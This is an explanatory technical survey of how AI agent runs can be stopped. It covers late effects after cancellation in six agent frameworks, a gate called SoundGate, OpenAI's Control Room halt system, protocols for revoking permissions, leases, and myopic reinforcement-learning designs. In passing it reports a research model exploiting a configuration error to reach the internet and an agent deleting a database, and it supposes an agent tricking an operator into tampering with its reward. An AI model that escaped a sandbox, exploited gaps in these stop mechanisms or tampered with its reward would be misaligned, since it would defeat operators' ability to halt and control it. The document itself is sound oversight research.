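A step cap or shared budget limits in advance how much a group of agents can do, but an operator who sees a run going wrong also needs a way to stop it partway through. Most agent software offers cancellation, which is a request that running work stop. Many libraries also offer timeouts, which make much the same request automatically when a deadline passes.

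In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the common assumption that a run does nothing more once the software reports it as cancelled. The tests covered six frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. In all six, at least one kind of tool could still change something after the framework had confirmed the cancellation.

### What a stop is supposed to mean

Khan tests the rule that no further effect of a run lands after the caller observes the stop. The caller is whatever started the run and is waiting for its result, usually another part of the developer's program. An effect lands when a tool has acted on the outside world and can't undo the action by itself, for example when it hands over an email for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. A cancelled tool can therefore keep drafting an email for another hour without breaking the rule, as long as it never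 sends the email.

No framework has a formal specification that guarantees this. Khan infers it from feature names, documentation and practitioners' advice to one another, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether each gap is a bug. That seems fair, since some of the behaviour comes from the underlying programming languages.

The rule matters because people and programs act on the report of a stop. If a program tries to refund a customer $80, receives a timeout and tries again, the customer gets $160 if the first refund also goes through. An operator who cancels an agent to restart it with better instructions could cause the same duplication.

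### Test programs without a model

Each test is a very small program in which plain functions replace an agent's tools. The tests don't use a language model, because the framework handles stopping a run and a model's varying output would only add noise.

In the cancellation test, the program starts a run containing a slow tool. The tool writes a single log entry, which stands in for an email or a payment. While the tool is running, the program cancels the run and the framework confirms that the run has stopped. If the log entry appears after that confirmation, the framework has failed. The timeout test is the same, but with a deadline instead of a cancellation. Khan fixed the criteria before running any tests, so each test has a yes-or-no answer.

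These tests can't show how often a failure happens to real users. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also built the proposed remedy. However, the verdicts were the same in at least three separate computing environments, and the program is short enough that anyone who maintains one of the frameworks could check it, without paying for a model.

The six frameworks are the Python version of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework (the successor to Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel), the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, which runs on Node, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Khan chose them to cover different ways of executing an agent's work, not by popularity ranking. Khan left out closed services that run on a vendor's servers because an outsider can't add logging inside them.

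Khan also tested the approval prompts that make an agent wait for a person's decision, and found that other actions in the same step could go ahead during the wait.

### Results by framework

| Framework | Cancelled tool on a worker thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Tool that exceeds a deadline |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph (Python) | Takes effect late | Stops | Takes effect late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Takes effect late | No result | Stops |
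| Microsoft Agent Framework | Takes effect late | Stops | Takes effect late |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Takes effect late | Stops | Stops if asynchronous; the library refuses to set a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI | Takes effect late | No result | Takes effect, and the caller has to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Takes effect late | Takes effect late |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread still took effect after the caller was notified of the cancellation. Khan reports results for an asynchronous tool in three of these frameworks, and it stopped cleanly in all three. Under Node, even the asynchronous tool took effect.

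LlamaIndex's own function for cancelling a run raises an error inside the workflow, but the error doesn't reach worker threads, so a tool running in one finishes anyway.

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found two direct reports from users of failed cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when it received the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. This doesn't quite match the clean timeout result in the table, and suggests that the result may depend on how the developer writes the tool. Two reports is a minimum, because someone who cancels a run and moves on might never notice a late effect, or might blame the tool.

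### Why the thread keeps going

Consider a tool that spends two seconds looking up an order and then issues a refund. The caller cancels the run after one second.

A developer can write the tool as an asynchronous function, which Python calls a coroutine. Many coroutines share one thread, the basic unit of running code inside a process, and an event loop runs another coroutine whenever one has to wait. After one second, while the refund tool is waiting for the order details, the event loop resumes it with a cancellation error at that line. Unless the developer's code catches the error and carries on, the function ends there, before it issues the refund.

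The developer could also write the tool as an ordinary function, which is often easier and may be the only choice if the tool uses an older library. An ordinary function doesn't hand control back while it waits, so running it on the event loop would freeze everything else. Frameworks avoid this by running the function in a worker thread, and the event loop waits for the thread's result as it would for any other.

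After one second, the cancellation reaches the event loop, which stops waiting and reports to the caller that the run is over, but the thread keeps running. Python has no general way to stop a thread from outside, because the thread might be halfway through updating data that the rest of the program uses. One second later, the lookup finishes and the thread issues the refund.

The two tools could have identical instructions for looking up an order and issuing a refund. Khan observes that whether cancellation works "depends invisibly on a tool's execution mode and on the host language". An operator pressing a stop button cannot see which kind of function the developer wrote.

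JavaScript has no such split between ordinary and asynchronous tools, but its asynchronous functions use promises, objects that stand for a result that will arrive later. A promise has no built-in way to interrupt the work behind it. Node instead offers an AbortSignal, a way to request that the work stop. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the signal, but the tool's chain of promises still continued to the refund. A tool could listen for the signal and stop before the refund, but only if its developer had written it to do so.

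Programmers call this cooperative cancellation, because the running code has to detect the request and act on it. Python's coroutines are also cooperative, but they seem to stop more reliably because Python delivers the request as an exception, which ends a function by default, whereas a JavaScript function has to check for the signal.

A framework could run each tool in a separate process and kill the whole process group. That would stop the work even if the tool has no code to handle cancellation, but the framework would have to start a process for every call, and killing the group might leave a file half written.

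Even clean cancellation can't stop a request the tool has already sent. If the caller cancels after 2.1 seconds, the refund request may already be on its way to the payment company, and ending the coroutine only stops the tool from reading the reply. Under Khan's definition this isn't a failure, because the tool had already given up control of the refund, but the customer still gets the money.

### Four answers to a missed deadline

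The frameworks agreed with one another much less on timeouts.

The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no setting for a time limit on a whole run. Khan therefore put the deadline in the surrounding program, as a developer would have to, and in both cases the tool's action took effect after the caller had received the timeout. These two results reflect Python's behaviour at least as much as any design choice in the frameworks. The action also took effect late in LangGraph.js, while LlamaIndex passed the test.

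In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the timeout for a single tool stops the tool if it is asynchronous. If the tool is an ordinary function, the library raises an error as soon as the developer tries to attach the timeout, before any agent has run. The developer then has to rewrite the tool or do without the timeout, but that is much better than an operator discovering the problem after a customer has been refunded twice. The check doesn't cover cancellation, and the library failed the worker-thread test.

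When a tool exceeds its time limit, CrewAI returns a timeout error only after the tool has finished and taken effect. With a one-second limit and a tool that takes ten minutes, the caller would presumably wait ten minutes for the error. CrewAI technically passes because nothing happens after it reports the stop, but Khan records the result as a separate kind of failure. A program that retried after the error would still issue a second refund.

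These differences are the most encouraging part of the results because they show that late effects can be avoided, for example by not offering a timeout that the framework cannot enforce.

### One call in flight

Khan ranks late effects after cancellation and timeouts as less serious than the approval failures, because the damage is limited to "one in-flight effect". In the bound from the first section, a cancelled run may add one more *b* for each tool call under way. A single agent that requests several tools at once could leave several late effects, and 20 subagents working in parallel could leave 20 or more. The number is still finite, and the late effects all arrive at about the time the tools would have finished anyway.

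A framework could pass every one of these tests and still not stop the script that sends a request every five minutes, or a scheduled job. By the time an operator cancels the run, the call that started the script or created the job is over, so the framework has nothing to cancel.

Frameworks have trouble stopping even a tool call that they started and are still tracking. Detached work is harder to stop, so the tests set only a lower limit on that difficulty.

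### Temporal and the heartbeat

Developers who want more reliable agents often use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can resume where it stopped after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, one of the best-known engines. Temporal divides a program into a workflow, which determines what to do next, and activities, which perform actions such as sending a request or charging a card.

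A long activity can send Temporal a heartbeat, a short message confirming that it is still running. Temporal can notify an activity of a cancellation only in its reply to a heartbeat. Khan wrote the same activity with and without heartbeats. The version with heartbeats received the cancellation and had no effect, while the version without them never received it and took effect after the caller had observed the cancellation.

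An activity that overran its deadline also took effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded that the activity had finished. Khan had limited every activity to a single attempt, so an automatic retry couldn't have caused the late effect.

Temporal documents all of this. Moving an agent to a sturdier engine like Temporal won't fix cancellation unless someone also adds heartbeats to the tools. Even with heartbeats, a tool that sends one every 30 seconds can miss a cancellation that arrives just after a heartbeat, and a tool waiting on one long request may have no chance to send one.

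### A gate in front of each effect

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, lets the thread keep running and tries to block only its effects on the outside world. It is a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool takes any action with an outside effect, it must send a request to SoundGate, and it proceeds only if SoundGate returns "release".

Take the refund tool on its worker thread again. The tool spends two seconds on the lookup and then submits a request with two labels, one for the run and one for the action, such as "refund:4821" for order 4821. SoundGate checks these in a fixed order:

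1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action and remembers having done so.

If the caller cancelled after one second and the program passed the cancellation on to SoundGate, the request fails the first check. The thread has wasted a second of computing, and the customer gets no refund. A check at the point where the effect would take place is called a fence.

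The second check covers retries after a timeout. If the program retries the refund within the same run, SoundGate detects the repeated label and rejects whichever request arrives second. This works only if both attempts use the same label, so a label built from the order number is safer than a random one.

SoundGate blocked the late effects in all six frameworks without changes to their code. However, the tool keeps computing after cancellation, and CrewAI's caller still has to wait past its deadline.

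SoundGate adds too little delay for speed to be a serious objection. Khan connected it to an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ran 20 customer-service episodes from a public benchmark. Each check took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The agent made 20 changes to the shop's records, all of them legitimate, and SoundGate released every one, though 20 changes are too few to show that it never blocks legitimate work.

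The agent can't act on the outside world while SoundGate is down, because a tool that gets no answer must treat the request as refused. This is probably the right choice for refunds. SoundGate can also keep a log on disk, so that its record of cancelled runs survives a restart.

A small gap remains between the release and the action. If the caller cancels after SoundGate has released the refund but before the tool has sent it, the refund still goes through. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate cannot call back an action it has released. For most tools the gap should be far shorter than the preceding two-second lookup, but it would be longer for a tool that requests permission well before it acts.

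### Every effect has to pass through

SoundGate protects only the tools that request its permission, so every tool that needs protection must do so, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The code for making the request is short, 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. Finding every tool that needs it is harder, and Khan calls this "the true integration cost". If a developer misses one, that tool can still produce late effects, as it did before, without any warning.

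On Linux, an administrator can expose a forgotten tool by restricting a group of processes so that they can reach only SoundGate's network address. The tool then fails with a network error the first time anyone uses it. A working system would presumably also need a permitted route for the requests that SoundGate releases. The network restriction doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, so Khan adds separate restrictions for files and for communication between processes.

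The shell is the difficult tool for a coding agent because it can do almost anything. If SoundGate treats each shell command as one action, it will release the single request to run `./send.sh &` and will not be notified of the 288 requests a day that follow.

The network restriction changes this because one of Khan's versions applies to a whole Linux control group, which would include the script. Anything the script sent when it executed every five minutes would have to go through SoundGate, under the label of the run that started it. SoundGate also has a command for closing a finished run, after which it blocks anything further from that run. If the operator's software closed each run at the end of the episode, the script would keep executing, but SoundGate would block whatever it tried to send.

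That would limit detached work without anyone having to find the process. It is an extrapolation, though, because Khan added the closing command to keep SoundGate's memory from filling up, and the cancellation tests involve single tool calls, not scripts that run for days. It would also do little about a scheduled prompt that starts a new run each time. Each run has its own label, so cancelling or closing Monday's run doesn't affect Tuesday's.

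### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a central system, named Control Room, to stop models in its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. The system covers every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents at work during training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

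Control Room checks a job when it requests more output from the model, whereas SoundGate checks when a tool is about to act. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system that detects a problem sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from covered jobs until Control Room is working again.

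An agent that takes 15 seconds a step could take two more steps in the 35 seconds a halt needs to take effect. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a halt order sent as it began would have taken effect too late. But 35 seconds is quick for stopping a long training run or an agent that has been running all night, and the halt doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

OpenAI describes Control Room as halting "model output", and the EconoTimes account also covers output but doesn't mention programs the model has already started. The mechanism that 凤凰网 describes would stop a leftover program from calling the model again, as long as its requests carried the halted job's ID. It would not by itself stop a script that never calls a model, because Control Room would have no request to block.

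When OpenAI halts a job, it may well also shut down the job's isolated computing environment, which would end the script. The environment also limits what a leftover script could reach, since OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access. That isolation has failed at least once, in September 2026, when OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If a model had used access like that to start a script, refusing the model's next request would have left the script running until someone closed the connection or killed the process.

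## Withdrawing permission from work already started

An operator who cancels a run sends it a request to stop. The operator can also withdraw the permission the work depends on, so that the queues, schedulers and payment services it uses reject its requests. This can work even if nobody knows where the process is running. But withdrawing all of the permission is hard, because an agent passes it on as it works by creating tokens, leaving messages for other programs and scheduling jobs.

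*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for ending all the authority that derives from one original grant, such as a user's permission for an agent to book travel, even when that authority has spread across several companies' systems.

### A booking that survives three stop signals

The protocol is a response to a counterexample, which a hotel booking can illustrate. Suppose an agent arranging a company meeting gets a hotel to hold 40 rooms. It then puts a message in a queue (a stored list of messages that one program leaves for another) telling a worker on a different server to confirm the booking at 6 pm.

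At 5:50 pm the user calls off the meeting. The user's software sends a cancellation, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the agent's process has exited. At 6 pm the worker reads the message and confirms the rooms with its own login, so the company owes the hotel for 40 rooms.

All three signals were accurate, but each covered only part of the work:

| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
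| :- | :- | :- |
| Acknowledged cancellation | A server received the request, and may have tried to act on it | The work continues, or something it started does |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens derived from it still work, and services carry out requests they had already accepted |
| Exited process | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queue entries and schedules remain |
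| One service reports no pending work | That service had nothing left when it checked | A message from another service arrives afterwards |

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve authority or pass it on. A credential does this directly, because whoever holds it can use it. A queue entry holds an instruction until a program reads it, and a timer or cron entry starts work later. A webhook is a web address that a service calls when a particular event happens, so it can start work months later if the event is rare. A reservation, such as the held rooms, may need only a confirmation to become a charge. Child processes, login sessions and records of requests awaiting a retry are also carriers.

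### What MCP and A2A require

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Its cancellation rules depend on the kind of request.

Under the core MCP specification, a server should stop processing an ordinary request that has been cancelled, free its resources and send no response. "Should" is weaker than "must" in such documents and allows exceptions for good reason. When a request times out, the July 2026 version calls for the sender to cancel it as well as stop waiting. This is sensible because timeouts in agent frameworks often leave the work running.

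*Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, handles longer jobs. The server returns a task ID at once, and the client (the agent's side of the connection) uses it to check on progress. The client can ask to cancel at any time, and the server must acknowledge the request. But according to the draft specification, the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A task can remain marked as working after the acknowledgement and later finish as completed.

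The client may also delete its own records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking whether it worked. This is convenient for a weather lookup, but for a payment it could remove the easiest way to discover that the cancellation failed.

Each task can have a time-to-live, which mainly concerns the task's record. After that time the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but the draft doesn't require the server to stop the underlying work. The time-to-live can also be unlimited.

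Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, often between organisations. A request to cancel an A2A task may also fail. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for an A2A software library, warns that the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. The A2A specification has a separate error for a task that is not in a cancelable state. Google Cloud's *Method* reference, which describes Google's version of the call, says the caller should expect no more updates about a cancelled task "if supported", but a lack of updates doesn't prove that the task's effects have stopped.

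A caller can't easily check for itself either. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This makes it practical for competing companies to connect their agents, but it also hides from the caller any queue entry or timer the other agent has created.

### Retiring a grant, step by step

Zhu and Wang give every original grant a version number and keep it in a ledger that survives crashes. Suppose the permission to arrange the meeting is version 7. When the user calls off the meeting at 5:50, the ledger permanently retires version 7. In the same transaction, it freezes the lists of services involved and messages already sent under that version.

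From then on, the issuer refuses to create, delegate, renew or widen any authority under version 7. The agent can't get another token or start a new subagent with the old permission. But work that already has permission keeps it for now, so the message about the hotel is still dangerous.

Next, each service installs a fence, which rejects any later request that depends on version 7. A queue might check the version of each message, and a scheduler might disable its triggers. The most important fence in this example is at the hotel's booking service, where confirming a booking results in a charge.

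The fences can't all appear at the same instant. Suppose the hotel's fence is ready four seconds after the ledger retires the grant. If the worker confirms the booking two seconds after the grant is retired, the hotel accepts it and must later produce a signed receipt showing that the confirmation came before the fence. The hotel refuses an attempt at 6 pm because its fence is then in place. Each service decides by the order of events in its own log, so nobody has to compare two companies' clocks.

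The protocol then accounts for messages in transit. After a queue sends its last message, both the queue and the worker's inbox are empty until the message arrives, so accurate reports from both could wrongly suggest that all the work is over. Every message between services therefore has a unique ID and must end in one recorded outcome: the recipient accepted it into a job that the protocol is tracking, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing the totals sent and received would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

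Finally, a verifier combines the signed reports and returns one of three results, which Zhu and Wang call Quiescent (stopped), Not-Quiescent (not stopped) and Indeterminate (unknown). Quiescent means only that the retired grant can't cause any new effect at the listed services. A process that was using the grant may still be running.

### Why unknown can't count as stopped

Suppose the agent also used a translation company whose system can't list its pending jobs, install a fence or confirm that it has finished. The operator will hear nothing from that system, whether it has no work left or has a callback set for next month that will order another 10,000 words.

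Any rule that reports "stopped" because of that silence will be wrong in the second case. A rule that never does so will miss some real stops, which is less dangerous. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier with only this evidence can avoid both errors. Waiting longer doesn't help unless something limits how late the callback can run, so the protocol never changes "unknown" to "stopped" just because time has passed.

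If one service doesn't respond and another is known to have a live job, the result is "not stopped", because one live job is enough to show that the work hasn't stopped. If the result is unknown, an operator can block payments to the company or cut its connection, but may not relabel the result.

The drawback is that one unreachable service can prevent a final answer forever. An operator with a dozen suppliers might see "unknown" so often that people start to ignore it. Even so, a false "stopped" would be worse for anyone about to restart the same job.

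### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 cases with expected outcomes set beforehand. All 17 came out as expected. The main comparison used a real worker process that first scheduled an action, then acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

| What happened besides the cancellation | Cases | The late action |
| :- | :- | :- |
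| Nothing | 2 | Accepted in both |
| The ledger retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| The ledger retired the grant and the service installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then the ledger restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process that had opened the ledger before the retirement | 1 | Refused |

The worker scheduled the action before any of these measures took effect, so the difference comes from the fence. Retirement alone failed because it only stops the grant from spreading.

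Other cases covered all three results. The verifier returned "unknown" for a service that revealed nothing and for one with a missing fence. It returned "not stopped" when a job was still open and when a message was still in transit. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

This is good evidence that the program follows its design. It doesn't show much about how the protocol would perform at a real hotel or cloud company, because everything ran locally and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and base their general claim on a proof, which applies only if its assumptions hold.

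### The services nobody listed

Above all, the proof assumes that the list of services is complete. If a service is missing from the list, the verifier could report "stopped" while work continues there. The operator would get no warning, whereas a listed service that can't supply evidence at least produces an "unknown".

Listing destinations in advance seems to be the weakest point for a coding agent. Someone can list the payment service and the company's own queue, but an agent with a shell and an internet connection can open an account somewhere new. The operator would need to block every unlisted destination, with network restrictions like those Khan adds to SoundGate. Zhu and Wang accept an outside gate like SoundGate as one possible fence, and their protocol combines the evidence from many fences.

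If the script that sends a request every five minutes goes through a listed gateway, a fence there would block it, as SoundGate could. If the script contacts an unlisted server directly, withdrawing the permission may have no effect.

The proof also requires that every protected action pass through a fence, and that the services report accurately and keep their fences after a crash. Few existing services could meet these conditions. The acknowledgement that MCP requires, for example, would not be enough, so a company would have to add a fence and a reliable record of pending work.

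The protocol does not reverse an action that a service accepted before its fence. If the hotel confirmed the rooms in those first four seconds, someone has to cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee, and the cancellation needs its own permission.

### One worker, two users

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) notes that shutting down an agent may also mean shutting down the subagents it has started. When a permission is withdrawn, stopping everything started under it is simple if each agent has one source of authority, but harder if two people use the same subagent.

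*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a capability, a permission that records who holds it, what it is for, which data it covers and where that data may go. A capability created from another can only be narrower. Revoking a capability also revokes every capability created from it, because a worker may resume after someone has cancelled its task. In five tests of that situation, DelegateGuard refused every late action, while a fixed list of approved tools allowed all five. Each check took one or two microseconds.

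Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, object to cutting off everything below a withdrawn delegation. They draw users and agents as points, with an arrow for each delegation. An agent keeps its authority as long as some path of arrows leads to it from an original source of authority. If *G* is the full diagram and *e* is the withdrawn arrow, the agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

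meaning those that some path reached before the withdrawal and none reaches afterwards.

Suppose Maya in sales and Tom in purchasing both use one worker agent, and Maya leaves the company. Cutting off the worker would stop Tom's jobs too. Under VERA's rule, the worker keeps its authority because it still has Tom's permission. But the rule determines only which agents keep their authority. If Maya had queued a discount email to 500 customers, and Tom's permission also covers customer email, the worker might use that permission to send her message.

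Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which permission each job is actually using:

| Job | Who can authorise it | After Maya's grant ends, under Zhu and Wang | Under DelegateGuard |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Maya's discount email | Maya | Refused | Refused |
| Tom's order for packaging | Tom | Continues | Continues |
| Stock report, begun under Maya's permission | Either | Continues if it switches to Tom's permission | Refused, though Tom could start it again |
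| Large payment | Both together | Refused | No equivalent |

Switching the job to Tom's permission requires a new check that his permission is current and sufficient. The job must stay the same and have no wider effects, and any subagents working on it must be switched separately. Someone should probably tell Tom that the report now runs in his name.

The DelegateGuard column assumes that the worker holds separate capabilities from Maya and Tom. Each capability has at most one parent, so revoking Maya's would not affect Tom's. This narrows the disagreement, because DelegateGuard need not disable a shared worker. It still has no way to move a running job from one person's permission to another's.

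Liu and colleagues replayed 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had a second valid delegation. In every case, VERA kept the agent authorised, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation disabled it. These results follow almost directly from the two rules. The more informative finding is that shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input they tested, but the researchers designed those workflows, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

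They also found that software can miss agents when several permissions are withdrawn at once and it checks each withdrawal separately. If Maya and Tom leave on the same day, the software might check Maya's departure and find that Tom still authorises the worker, then check Tom's and find that Maya does, and so revoke nothing. It has to remove both arrows before looking for a path. In randomly generated diagrams, checking separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches.

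Preserving shared work seems the better default when an employee leaves or a project ends. If an attacker may have taken control of the worker itself, the operator should disable the whole agent, even if Tom has given it permission to run.

### Permission that lapses

All these systems require somebody to withdraw a permission, whereas a permission granted as a lease ends at a set time unless somebody renews it.

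The idea comes from Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989), a paper about computers that keep local copies of files stored on a server. Before changing a file, the server needs approval from every computer relying on a copy of it. If one of them has crashed, the server could wait forever. Gray and Cheriton gave each computer a lease, which is the right to rely on its copy for a limited time, so the server never waits longer than the time left on the lease.

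A payment service or network gateway could accept an agent's requests for only ten minutes after each renewal. If the script that runs every five minutes depends on such a gateway and the renewals stop, it can get about two more requests through. The term 288*T* in the bound from the first section then becomes roughly 2.

Leases have a clear advantage when the operator loses contact with a service, because they expire without a message. A withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the service, and the work may continue until then. However, the service enforcing a lease needs a reliable clock. If the clock runs a minute slow, the permission lasts a minute too long.

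Short leases also help with forgotten jobs, since the permission expires without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. As with Claude Code's seven-day expiry, this benefit disappears if the agent can renew the permission itself. Asking a person to renew it every ten minutes would be impractical, so the controlling software could renew short leases as long as a person confirms the job every 90 days, as suggested for scheduled jobs.

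Leases are more likely than a withdrawal protocol to interrupt useful work. Suppose a data import takes eight hours and the controller that renews its lease goes offline for 15 minutes. With a ten-minute lease, the import loses its permission partway through, perhaps leaving half the records in place. Under a withdrawal protocol, it would have continued. A 24-hour lease would also avoid the interruption, but it would let the script that sends a request every five minutes send up to 288 more after the last renewal.

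An operator can use both. Tran-Truong and colleagues left expiry times out of their prototype but note that others could add them. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that part of the work has stopped, provided the service has a trusted clock, a known margin for delay, and rules that also cover any authority derived from the original. An unreachable service would then count as "unknown" only until its lease and the margin had run out. This doesn't break the rule against treating silence as success, because the service is enforcing a deadline known in advance. Anything it accepted before the deadline still has to be accounted for.

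## Reinforcement-learning proposals for effects after the episode

Fences and expiring permissions limit work that an agent has already started. Some researchers have instead proposed training agents so that they have less reason to start harmful work. These proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn higher rewards.

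An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones according to a discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99 per tick, a reward one tick away counts for 99% of its full value, and a reward two ticks away for 0.99², or about 98%. Training can also ignore all rewards beyond a certain number of ticks, known as the horizon.

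### Actions that last many ticks

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that every action takes one tick, which suits a move in chess better than compiling a program. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the theory to "options", courses of action that can last any number of ticks. An option has three parts:

1. The initiation set lists the situations in which the agent may start the option.
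2. The policy chooses individual actions while the option lasts.
3. The termination condition gives the probability, in each situation, that the option ends there.

For example, an agent can start an option for opening a door only where there is a door. The option's policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An option can also time out, and the agent can interrupt it if it expects more reward from switching to something else.

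Options make planning faster. Sutton and colleagues tested them in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan of square cells, with four rooms joined by hallways. After two rounds of calculation, the planning program had found a good route from every cell when it used options for walking to a hallway, but only from the cells closest to the goal when it used single-cell moves.

Suppose an option lasts *k* ticks, earns rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ along the way, and leaves the agent in a situation worth *V*. Its value at the start is the average, over everything that might happen, of

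*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + γᵏ*V*.

The exponent in the last term is the number of ticks that have passed, even though the agent made only one decision to start the option. With five-minute ticks, a day has 288 of them. At γ = 0.99, a reward waiting at the end of a day-long option is worth

0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.055

of its face value. If the training software counted the whole day as one decision, the same reward would be worth 0.99, or 18 times as much. An agent trained that way would have a reason to pack its waiting into long actions, because waiting a day would cost it no more than waiting five minutes.

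Options don't model work that continues after an episode well, however, because by definition every option must end when the episode does. Formally, an episode ends in a final state that leads only to itself and gives no further reward, but real servers keep running. It is more accurate to treat launching a script as an ordinary action that takes one time step and changes the state of the environment, which then includes a running process.

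### What an agent aims at and what it causes

A discount or a short horizon limits which rewards can influence an agent's choice, but does not limit what happens afterward.

Suppose the trainers subtract one point for every unwanted request that an agent's script sends, and the script sends one every five minutes. With γ = 0.99 per tick, all the requests it will ever send add up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

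The script sends about 105,000 requests in its first year. In the agent's calculation, the entire future subtracts 100 points, about 94 of them for the first day. If the episode ends after an hour and the trainers stop counting then, only about a dozen requests affect the agent's choice.

An agent can also leave something running without aiming at any later effect. Say a user asks an agent to fix a sales dashboard that shows outdated figures. The agent earns one point if the figures are current when the episode ends, and loses 0.01 for each step. Repairing the fault takes eight steps, for a reward of 0.92. Starting a loop that reloads the figures every minute takes one step, for a reward of 0.99. The agent chooses the loop because it takes fewer steps, and the loop may still be running a year later.

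An agent that ignores the future also has one less reason to clean up. Stopping a leftover test server would take one more step, with a penalty of 0.01, and would earn nothing unless the trainers rewarded it before the episode ended.

A short horizon still removes the agent's incentive to start a process today to raise its reward next week, for example by tampering with a future evaluation. Such a plan could do much more damage than a forgotten server. But most of the leftover servers and test runners that Cursor's users reported were by-products of ordinary tasks, and a short horizon would not have prevented those.

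### A sealed room with an operator

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a physical barrier. They worried that a very capable agent might seize control of its reward and of the people who could stop it. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

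The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer completes the episode before the door opens, giving a reward of zero for every remaining tick.

The agent chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Changes in the outside world therefore can't increase that reward, so the agent has no reason to seek them, even if it knows exactly how to cause them.

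Cohen and colleagues point out that detached work exposes a gap in this argument. The agent might come to believe that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later, rather than the number the operator typed. It might then wonder what would happen if it had "tricked the operator into initiating a process" that changes the stored number after the operator leaves. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs about the reward fit the agent's experience equally well.

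Their remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Keeping track of the outside world while the door is closed should take more memory than treating it as frozen until the door opens. They prove that if the penalty on memory is strong enough, the agent will very probably settle on models in which outside events cannot affect its current reward.

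The proof assumes that tracking the outside world takes more memory. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with the finding that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the simulated environment. This evidence is suggestive but fairly indirect. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and they offer informal arguments about the agent's behaviour before then. Nobody could run the full algorithm, since it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Boxed Myopic AI is therefore a theoretical result, with no tests in a gridworld or on a language model.

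Even if everything works as intended, the operator leaves the room remembering what was on the screen. Suppose the operator asks for a script to archive old customer records, finds the answer convincing, and installs it as a nightly cron job that may run for years. The agent had no incentive to make the script harmful, or to make it correct beyond what the operator could check.

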